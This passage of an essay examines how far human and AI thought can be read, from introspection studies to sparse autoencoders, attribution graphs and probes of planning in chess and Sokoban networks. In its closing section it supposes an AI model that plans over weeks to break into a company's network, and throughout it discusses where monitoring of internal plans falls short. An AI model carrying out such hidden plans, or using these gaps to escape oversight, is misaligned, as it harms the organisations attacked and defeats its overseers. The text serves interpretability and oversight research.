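They also object to the comparison because one of the questionnaires asks how often people talk to themselves in particular situations, such as after making a mistake. Comparing this with random moments is like comparing how often people carry umbrellas in the rain with how often they carry them on any day. This explains part of the gap, but not the 68%, which came from questions about inner experience in general. Those answers have a different problem. The students estimated what portion of their experience was each of five kinds, including inner speech, images and feelings, and their average estimates added up to 282%. The kinds can overlap, but taken literally this would mean having nearly three of them at once, on average, all day.

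The questionnaire percentages are therefore probably too high, and Hurlburt's may be too low, but there is no independent record of anyone's inner experience to check them against. *Relations among questionnaire and experience sampling measures of inner speech* compared people's general descriptions of their inner speech with their own reports from particular moments. The 51 participants first described their inner speech in general, then answered similar questions whenever a phone app alerted them. Their general descriptions matched their reports from the moment well on how abbreviated their inner speech was (a correlation of 0.69), but not on how much of it judged their own behaviour (0.03).

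None of these methods suggests that people think in words all the time. They also provide little evidence about difficult reasoning, since people aren't doing any at most random moments in a day. Someone who seldom thinks in words on the bus may do so constantly while filling in a tax return.

### Explaining a choice afterwards

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 shoppers which pair was the best quality. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly all said no.

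Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation work out a likely reason from what they believe about such choices. For example, a shopper who knows that people choose stockings for how they feel will say that these ones felt better. In experiments supporting this, outsiders who had only heard the situation described gave much the same reasons as the people who had been in it. If those people had privileged access to their own reasons, they should have done better than the outsiders.

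The stocking study is weaker evidence than it seems. As Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014, shoppers may have inspected the pairs from left to right and kept preferring the latest one unless it seemed worse. They would then have chosen the rightmost pair more often, but not because it was on the right. A shopper who said "it felt smoother than the last one" might have been reporting the comparison correctly, even though the difference was imaginary.

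Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to know that a person's explanation of a choice was wrong. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, they showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

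Participants noticed the switch at once in about 13% of these trials. Counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something, the researchers put detection at no more than 26%. In most of the other trials, people explained a choice they had not made. One participant said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had actually chosen wore none. The researchers compared these explanations with explanations of real choices and found no clear difference in how emotional, specific or certain they were.

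The effect, known as choice blindness, shows that a listener cannot tell from how fluent or confident an explanation sounds whether it gives the speaker's real reasons. It does not show how often people are wrong about their reasons for choices that nobody has tampered with. The choices studied were also unimportant, and people may remember their reasons for buying a house better than their reasons for preferring a photograph.

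### Thinking aloud

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the accuracy of a report depends on what people have to report and when. Suppose someone multiplies 36 by 24 in their head and says "four thirty-sixes, 144; twenty thirty-sixes, 720; so 864". Those numbers were already in short-term memory for the calculation, so saying them aloud adds little to the task. If the person also has to explain why they split 24 into 20 and 4, they must give a reason they may never have thought about. If they are asked an hour later, they may have to reconstruct even the numbers.

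This implies that thinking aloud should not change performance, but explaining one's thoughts during the task should. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this in 2011 by combining 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy (a correlation of −0.03), while explaining or describing one's thoughts improved it. Both made people slower.

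These results show that thinking aloud does not disturb the thinking much, but they don't show whether the reports are true. To check that, researchers have to compare the words with something else, such as mistakes, timing or eye movements. If the person multiplying 36 by 24 says "710" where the correct step is 720 and then answers 854, the spoken number accounts for the error exactly. In the 1970s, Allen Newell and Simon went further by recording people thinking aloud over puzzles in which letters stand for digits, and writing programs that reproduced much of the order in which a person tried things.

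Ericsson and Simon did not claim that such reports are complete. A strong chess player may see a good move at once because the position looks familiar. The player is aware of the move but not of the process of recognising the position, and so cannot report that process. Thinking aloud might also interfere with sudden insights. Jonathan Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks reported in 1993 that people solved fewer insight puzzles when they had to speak, though Fox and colleagues found no such harm across tasks in general.

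The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson asked people what had caused a judgement, usually after they had made it, whereas Ericsson and Simon recommended asking people only to voice what they were already attending to. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than observers do about what they are attending to and planning to do. So someone's running commentary on a task deserves more trust than their later account of why they made a choice, and neither will include a process they never noticed.

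### Are words only a trace?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal, that it is hard and probably impossible to make a powerful AI by training it entirely to imitate human words. "Words only trace our real thoughts", he wrote, and people can examine only the surface of their thinking, and even that only partly. Nobody can put the rest into a dataset, so the AI would learn from an impoverished part of human thinking. He allowed one exception, a system powerful enough to contain inner intelligences that figure humans out, but argued that it would no longer be working as an imitation of human thought.

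If he is right, developers cannot get a powerful AI with human-like, readable thoughts just by having it copy what people write. MIRI's own Visible Thoughts Project had set out to test whether something close to this would work.

The evidence supports his premise that words leave out much of human thought. People with severe aphasia reason without words, Hurlburt's participants report thoughts that contain no words, and the chess player cannot describe how a position became familiar. But "trace" is the wrong word for some of what people say and write. In the multiplication, 144 and 720 are steps of the calculation. Someone who multiplies two six-digit numbers on paper depends on the written figures because they cannot hold them all in memory. For that part of the work, a reader sees the intermediate results the person used.

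Yudkowsky's conclusion about training does not follow from this premise alone, because a process that people cannot describe may still leave evidence in what they do. None of the shoppers mentioned position, but Nisbett and Wilson found its effect by counting their choices. A dataset can contain such choices, and a network that learned to predict them well might have to represent the effect, even if no explanation in the data mentions it. This is close to the exception that Yudkowsky allowed. His argument as stated also does not cover many current models, because developers reward them for correct answers as well as training them to imitate text.

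The exception does little to help someone who wants to read the network's thinking. The network has to hold whatever it infers about unspoken human thought in its activations, and the people it learned from never put that thought into words.

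## What makes a network's internal vectors hard to read?

To see what a network has inferred but not written, a person has to start from its activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the residual stream at each token is a vector of 2,304 numbers. A person would learn nothing from reading them, because the individual numbers have no meanings of their own and the network stores more concepts than the vector can keep separate.

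### Numbers without meanings of their own

Neural networks mostly use a distributed representation, which spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A local code, the simplest kind, would be easier to read. It gives every concept its own number, so a person needs only a list of which number goes with which concept. Neuroscientists once took seriously the idea that the brain works this way, with a "grandmother cell" that responds only to one's own grandmother.

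Suppose a vector of two numbers has to hold two concepts, Texas and violin. In a local code, Texas might be (1, 0) and violin (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) for Texas and (−0.71, 0.71) for violin, which differ only in the sign of the first number. The rotation loses no information, but one has to know the Texas direction to check for Texas. The check multiplies each number in the vector by the matching number in the Texas direction and adds the results. The sum is 1 if the vector holds Texas and 0 if it holds violin.

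Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that one could transform all of a model's word vectors in this way and adjust the weights that read them to match. The model would behave the same, but the numbers in its vectors would be completely different, so little pushes training toward a version in which single numbers mean something. Much the same is true of the residual stream. The numbers inside the MLP layers, called neurons, are more likely to be meaningful, because the network applies a threshold to each one separately, which can encourage concepts to line up with single neurons. Some neurons respond to one clear concept, but this seems to be rare in language models.

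### Five concepts in two dimensions

Someone who knows which direction represents each concept can undo a rotation exactly. But knowing the directions isn't always enough to remove the errors caused by superposition, in which a network stores more concepts in a vector than the vector has dimensions.

Suppose the same two numbers have to hold five concepts: Texas, violin, rain, chess and salt. Only two directions can be at right angles in two dimensions, so the network spreads the five evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When one concept is active, a reader who checks for the others gets false signals. For directions of length 1, the size of the signal is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 at 72 degrees and −0.81 at 144 degrees. When two concepts are active, their vectors add, and so do the signals:

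| Concept checked for | Direction | Reading if only Texas is active | Reading if Texas and violin are active | Reading if Texas and rain are active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0° | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| Violin | 72° | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| Rain | 144° | −0.81 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Chess | 216° | −0.81 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| Salt | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If only Texas is active, the network can remove the false signals by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing anything negative with zero. This leaves zero for the others and 0.69 for Texas, which the network can scale back up to 1. The network can also detect Texas and violin together, though both look stronger than they are. It can't detect Texas and rain together, because their vectors add up to exactly 0.62 times the violin direction, and only violin is left after the subtraction. No tool could tell from this vector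 alone whether it stood for Texas and rain or for a weakly active violin.

This does little harm if each concept is rarely active. If each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 2% of inputs, and only about half of those cases involve a pair that cancels, like Texas and rain. If the network instead kept two concepts at right angles and dropped the other three, it would miss an active concept on 14% of inputs. But if each concept were active half the time, two or more would occur together on 81% of inputs, and superposition would spoil most of the readings.

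Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data containing five concepts. When the concepts were active on most inputs, the networks stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When the concepts were rare, the networks stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real models.

Real vectors contain many more numbers, which makes each false signal smaller. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so a network can use far more than 10,000 directions with little interference between them. The network works despite this interference because training has adjusted its thresholds to the noise. A person reading the vector has to find the directions first, and there may be many more of them than numbers in the vector.

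### Searching for the directions

A probe can find a direction for a concept that a researcher already has in mind. To look for concepts nobody has thought of, researchers often train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of another network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained several sparse autoencoders on activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, taken while it processed 500 million tokens of web text.

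For each activation x, the autoencoder computes a much longer list of strengths, z. In these experiments the list had 73,728 entries, nearly all of them zero:

z = f(Wx + b)

W and b contain learned numbers, and f turns negative or small results into zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector c:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

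In the standard version, training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many directions or using them strongly, and the researcher chooses λ to balance the two. Some versions have no penalty and instead keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

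A feature is one of these directions together with its strength, which varies from token to token. Nothing in the autoencoder's training refers to human concepts. Researchers hope that an autoencoder that can rebuild the activations from a few directions at a time has found the directions the network uses.

An autoencoder that had learned the directions of all five concepts could represent the vector for Texas and rain as both concepts at full strength, with a penalty of 2λ, or as violin at 0.62, with a penalty of 0.62λ. It would use violin because the penalty is smaller. This preference for fewer concepts often gives the right answer, since one active concept is usually more likely than two, but here Texas and rain were both active.

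The features come without names, so researchers usually have a language model describe them. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages on which a feature was most active and asked for a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A separate copy of the model was then given this description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and had to identify that half. The description's score is the second copy's accuracy, and guessing would score 0.5.

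Errors can enter at each of these steps. The rebuilt vector never exactly matches the original. One of the better autoencoders in the study captured 85% of the variance in the activations, and nobody knows what was in the other 15%. In a larger dictionary, a feature for dogs may split into one for each breed, and the training doesn't determine which version is right. A feature can also fail to activate where its label suggests it should. One for words that begin with S might not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead, so a reader who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that the network had not detected the letter. Labels are based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly and may not fit those that activate it weakly. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, and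 only about 30% of the features matched in one of their main comparisons.

### Testing the dictionaries

Real models have no list of true features to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were common and others very rare, as seems to be the case in language models. All four types of autoencoder captured about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Autoencoders are therefore most likely to miss rare concepts, which might include the kind an overseer worries about.

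The researchers then compared ordinary autoencoders on real activations with ones whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. The near-random ones scored almost as well:

| Test | Fully trained | Kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a city and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

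These near-random directions could still move considerably, since each only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. That turn can give a direction a cosine of 0.6 with one that the network uses, whereas an unchanged random direction would typically have about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions, the autoencoders captured only 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and scores for changing facts fell to about 0.6. The autoencoders still detected known concepts almost as well, probably because a few of the 73,728 random features will match any concept by chance.

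So the test results do depend on what an autoencoder has learned, but less than people had assumed. A convincing label is weak evidence that the network uses the concept. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the most widely used set of tests. On two of them, an autoencoder could score worse the longer it trained. The most reliable test, which checks features against 113 datasets of labelled text, could distinguish very different autoencoders but was poor at separating variants of the same design. Better tests seem possible. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports new measures that match features to concepts people have marked in the pictures. Scores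 on these measures dropped sharply for untrained and random autoencoders.

Even a perfect dictionary would not show how features affect one another. In the example with five concepts, a researcher who traced the connections would find that Texas promotes violin with a strength of 0.31, but this is only a by-product of packing the concepts together. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, suggest that such meaningless connections may be the main obstacle to understanding a whole model, rather than its response to one prompt. Testing every connection is impractical, because a dictionary of ten million features has a hundred trillion pairs. Their note is informal, and they ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

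### Do people find the features easier to understand?

Most of these scores come from software, but in *Local vs distributed representations*, Colin and colleagues (2024) asked people instead. They took 80 neurons from ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs, and used a form of dictionary learning to find a direction related to each one. On every trial, a participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that hardly activated it, then had to say which of two further pictures belonged with the first nine. This is easy if the first nine have something visible in common.

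Across three experiments with 560 participants, people did significantly better with the directions than with the neurons, and the difference was greatest in the deepest layers. People might have been sorting just by subject, for example by noticing that only one set contained monkeys, so a second experiment chose the two sets from similar categories where possible. The directions also had a larger effect on the network's output, since setting one to zero lowered the score for the correct category more than setting a neuron to zero did.

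The study supports looking for directions rather than studying single neurons, but it concerns pictures. A participant can match a picture without being able to say what the feature is, and many features in a language model have no visible counterpart. The evidence for text is weaker. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic compared 162 features and neurons from a small language model and also found the features much easier to interpret, but one of the researchers did all the scoring.

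### Can a vector hold a sentence?

So far, we have treated a vector as a collection of concepts with different strengths. Such a collection cannot distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", because both contain the same concepts. For example, a network that adds up a vector for each word gets the same total for both sentences. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn challenged neural networks partly on the grounds that anyone who can think one of these thoughts can think the other. A network with a separate unit for each whole sentence can tell the sentences apart, but it doesn't explain why the two abilities go together. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network could account for human thought only by implementing a system of symbols, in which case the explanation would come from the symbols.

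Paul Smolensky answered with tensor products, which he described in full in 1990. His method gives each word and each position its own vector, multiplies each word's vector by the vector for its position, and adds up the results. For example, "boat house" (a shed for boats) and "house boat" (a boat that people live in) use the same words in different positions. Let boat be (1, 2) and house (3, 1), and let the first position be (1, 1) and the second (1, −1). The tensor product multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the position's vector, so boat in first position is (1, 1, 2, 2).

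| | "boat house" | "house boat" |
|---|---|---|
| First word with first position | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, 3, 1, 1) |
| Second word with second position | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) |
| Sum | (4, −2, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

Adding the word vectors alone would give (4, 3) for both phrases. With tensor products, the phrases differ, and one can recover each word exactly. For "boat house", averaging the first two numbers of the sum and then the last two gives the first word, (1, 2), or boat. Taking half the difference within each pair gives the second word, (3, 1), or house. But each number in the sum mixes both words, and someone shown only (4, −2, 3, 1) would not know that it contained a phrase.

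This proves that vectors can hold such structure, but not that trained networks use it. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and colleagues (2026) looked for it in several networks. They most thoroughly studied GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using arithmetic, logic, short computer programs and three kinds of grammar exercise. They fitted a tensor-product formula to the model's vectors, then replaced its own vectors for the problem with the formula's output in every layer and let the model answer. Its accuracy on each task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal.

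They also edited single parts of the structure. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the formula's vector for a 3 in that position and added its vector for an 8. The model should then answer −34 instead of −14. Edits of this kind worked 98% of the time. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" to the economists, and the model continued as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives worked 98% of the time, and moving longer phrases such as "near the river" worked 89% of the time. The average across 31 kinds of edit was 90%. An edit counted as a success only if it produced one particular new answer, as with the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

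The researchers could usually replace a word by editing only the vectors at that word's own position, but to move a word to another role in the sentence, they had to edit the vectors at other positions too. Someone who read only the vectors at "polite" might therefore learn which word it was without learning which person the model represented as polite.

McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct sentences from GPT-OSS's vector at the final full stop. It got 71% of complicated sentences exactly right from the model's own vectors, and 96% from the formula's tidier versions of those vectors. They infer that the network contains a noisy approximation of the symbolic structure rather than an exact system of symbols.

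The formula and the edits explain well how vectors could represent who loves whom, but they don't fully explain why someone who can think that one person loves another must also be able to think the reverse. Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge could be read as either question. McCoy and colleagues note that networks often do badly with familiar words in new positions. In a 2020 experiment, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. A network may have developed orderly vectors only for the combinations in its training data.

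The results are encouraging but limited for someone trying to read a network. The researchers had to propose the positions themselves, such as "adjective describing the object", and tested only simple sentences and problems with a known structure. Nobody has done this for a page of ordinary text. The formula also describes the finished vectors but doesn't explain how the network computes them.

If networks do combine words and positions this way, that may explain part of the trouble with dictionaries. A sparse autoencoder treats every feature as a separate item, so it might need one for cats as the subject of a sentence and another for cats as the object. With 50,000 words and 100 positions, it would need five million features, whereas a tensor product needs only 50,100 vectors. Zhang and McCoy (2026) show in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that the same account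 applies to other tools. For example, a probe for the subject of a sentence does what the averaging did for "boat house", and probes they built from the formula worked about as well as probes trained in the usual way.

### Are the matrices to blame?

In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky complained that nobody knows what goes on inside AI's "giant inscrutable matrices", the tables of numbers a network uses to transform its vectors. The phrase suggests that AI built another way would be easier to understand.

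Defenders of neural networks reply that networks are hard to read because what they learn is complicated. A model that predicts human text well has had to learn about chemistry, gossip, tax law and much else. Any system that predicted it equally well would be about as complicated, so a different format would not help much. One can convert many neural networks into decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, but the tree could be too large for anyone to read. Brains are also huge networks of fairly similar units, so general intelligence may require such a network. On this view, hoping for a readable alternative distracts people from studying the systems that exist.

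The best objection to this argument is that, although there may be no simple alternative, the subject matter doesn't account for all of the difficulty. Networks add problems of their own, such as superposition. For example, five unrelated concepts are simple subject matter, and if each had its own number, anyone with a key could easily read the vector. But if the network squeezes them into two numbers, Texas and rain together can be mistaken for violin. That difficulty comes entirely from how the network stores the concepts.

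Developers may also be able to make a system easier to read by building it from separate parts and limiting what passes between them, so that people have fewer places to look. Chess programs show that readable designs can work up to a point. For decades, programmers wrote the rules for evaluating a position by hand, and the programs played very well. But neural networks eventually evaluated positions better and replaced those rules, which made the programs stronger but harder to read.

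Better tools could reduce the difficulty that comes from storage, but not the amount there is to read. Suppose a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B labeled every feature correctly, and 160 features were active in each vector. A ten-token prompt passes through 26 layers and produces 260 vectors, so a complete reading would contain about 41,600 labels.

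## Can a plan held in vectors be read before it is carried out?

A plan would account for only a few of those 41,600 labels. Someone who wants to know what a network will do next needs to read only those few, but has to find them in time to act on them. Researchers have found plans in a commercial language model and in networks that play chess or solve puzzles and have never processed any language. If people can read the plans of the chess and puzzle networks, a plan doesn't have to be in words to be legible.

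### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, ignoring the rhyme until it reached the last word, or it could have picked "rabbit" at the start and written a line that led up to it. The researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

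They used an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to one output token and how much each contributed to later features. A sparse autoencoder finds features in a vector but doesn't show how the network computed that vector. To build an attribution graph, researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a network whose features replace the MLP layers (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are typically active at each token.

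The replacement is imperfect. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the version with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts. When researchers study a particular prompt, they therefore add whatever the transcoder got wrong as a separate "error" item, which they can't interpret. They also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. Each feature's effect on a later one is then a simple multiplication:

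contribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

Suppose a feature for words that rhyme with "it" has a strength of 2 and connects to a feature for "rabbit" with a weight of 0.6. It contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the "rabbit" feature. If a feature for carrots adds 0.5, the total is 1.7, and the "rabbit" feature becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Software removes the features and connections that matter least to the output, which typically leaves about a tenth of the items in the graph and loses about a fifth of the behaviour it explains. Hundreds of items and tens of thousands of connections can remain, so a person sorts the features into groups and names them.

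The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break after the first line. Before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers then tested this on the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they activated "green" there, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Making the same change at other tokens had no effect.

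The planned word also shaped the words before it. The features for "rabbit" promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like", and suppressing "rabbit" changed that part of the line. This plan affected more of the text than the plan for "accountant", which affected only the choice between "a" and "an". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. For example, after the line "There once was a bot named Claude", the model wrote "Who loved to chat like a rabbit".

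These experiments show that the model had a plan before carrying it out, and that people could change the plan. They are weaker evidence that anyone could have read it in advance. The researchers built the graph by starting from "rabbit", which the model had already written, and working backwards. To predict the ending, someone would have to examine the line break without knowing the last word, pick out the features for possible last words from all the others, and judge whether the model would write "rabbit" or "habit".

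The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, either the transcoder lacked a feature for the planned word or the model hadn't planned one. Because the researchers fixed the attention patterns, their graphs also show what information attention moved but not why it moved. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, reports that a group including researchers from Google DeepMind and EleutherAI has replicated and extended work with attribution graphs.

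### Looking ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. The network chooses a move in one forward pass, so any looking ahead has to happen within its 15 layers. Even without the search program, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

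The network is a transformer with one vector for each of the 64 squares of the board, whereas a language model has one for each token. It scores a possible move using the final vectors at the squares where the move starts and ends. The researchers guessed that it might also store future moves at the squares those moves involve.

To find positions in which looking ahead would help, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the chess network Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If Leela chooses the knight move because of the rook move, damaging Leela's vector for h4 should make it less likely to choose the knight move.

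The researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied one square's vector from the altered run into the normal run. At layer 10, copying the vector for the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The altered square and the square where the first move lands also matter, for obvious reasons. Among the other 61 squares, even the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to only about 37%.

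Part of the mechanism was also visible. In one part of the network's attention, a single connection often carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In over a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this connection had an effect at least equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18%. Cutting the 4,095 other connections in that part had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted the third move's landing square correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

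The puzzle database listed the best sequence of moves for each position, so the researchers knew which squares to examine. They left out puzzles that Leela failed because, even if it had been looking ahead, they wouldn't have known which moves it was considering. This limits what the study shows about monitoring, since an overseer most needs to read a plan when it is unexpected.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the earlier tests on "forgotten" puzzles, which the network solves partway through its layers but then gets wrong, to find out whether look-ahead fails on them or works but is overridden. Its subtitle, "Learned Priors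 Override Look-Ahead", indicates that the network's general preferences about moves can outweigh what it found by looking ahead. Someone could therefore correctly read a plan in a middle layer and still predict the wrong move.

Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from DeepMind's AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who became better at solving positions that illustrated the concepts. This suggests that people can learn some of what a network represents even if they have no word for it. But four grandmasters are a small and unusually expert group. Jenner and colleagues also point out that the study didn't examine whether AlphaZero looks ahead. Someone who has learned a general idea about chess still may not know what the network plans to do in a particular game.

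### Routes on a grid

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move, so it can keep working on a plan. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square of the grid.

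The researchers guessed that the network would represent, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never. They let the agent play 3,000 levels, recorded what it did, and trained probes to predict these answers from the network's numbers for a single square. The probes did far better than probes given only the board, so they weren't just working out the answers from the board.

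Anyone can read the result if the answers are drawn as arrows on the grid. The arrows mostly form routes from boxes to targets, and they change as the network computes. In one level, the network started with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built 200 levels in which it could take a short path or a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short path and a direction vector to the first square of the long path. When they did this in the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. In another 200 levels, they tried to make it push a box along a longer route. This worked 80.6%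 of the time, compared with 4.1% for random vectors.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used harder levels that the agent couldn't solve greedily. Their probe for box directions correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Another probe predicted the agent's own steps fairly well, but changing the vectors that probe read from rarely changed what the agent did.

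A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each with one number for every square, and many channels have a clear meaning of their own. One might have a high value on every square from which a box will move right. This is close to the local code that language models mostly lack. The researchers could change the agent's actions more reliably through these channels than through the probes:

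| What researchers changed | How they found it | Agent changed its action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Box directions | Probe | 82.5% |
| Box directions | Channels | 86.3% |
| Agent directions | Probe | 20.7% |
| Agent directions | Channels | 53.2% |

In these figures, a test counts as a success if the agent took any of the alternative directions the researchers tried. When they tested the box probe on every direction, including pushes that would get a box stuck, the average success rate was 49.3%. The figures for the agent's own steps are lower partly because the channels for those steps matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

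The researchers also used the channels to work out much of how the network plans. The network extends routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last steps. If two routes conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. When the researchers strengthened the weights that extend routes by a factor of 1.4, an agent trained on 10 × 10 grids solved a 40 × 40 level. They still couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels.

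Reading the plan can also explain behaviour that looks pointless. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plans were worse than usual at the start of these circles and improved faster than usual during them. Making the agent wait for six steps before its first move removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent seems to have learned to walk in circles to gain time for planning, which would be hard to tell from its movements alone.

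### What the board supplies

Leela and the Sokoban network never learned any words, yet people can read parts of their plans, so a plan can be legible without words. But the board gave researchers a set of familiar things that a plan might contain, which is much of what words usually provide. In Sokoban, the probes had only five possible answers for each square. Researchers also knew from the networks' layout where to look for each answer. In the rhyme study, the planned item was an English word, so the researchers could recognise its feature from the passages that activated it.

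A long plan can be easier to read than a short one. The Sokoban probe could predict a box move 50 steps ahead, while the line about the rabbit has only seven words. But the Sokoban plan is easier to read, because its steps are all of the same kind and the whole route fits on a picture of the grid. The Leela study looked only two moves beyond the current one, and the researchers needed each puzzle's solution to know where to look.

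The rhyme study depended less on knowing the answer beforehand. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, but they found a plan in the attribution graph. Attribution graphs may therefore be more useful than probes for finding unexpected plans, though they take work to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced person can usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, but needs more time for follow-up tests.

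### Plans without a board

Overseers may worry about a model that plans to break into a company's network over several weeks and changes its approach as it learns more. Such a plan has no fixed list of possible steps. To train probes as the Sokoban researchers did, someone would also need many completed examples with a record of what the model did next, and there are none if no model has ever carried out such a plan.

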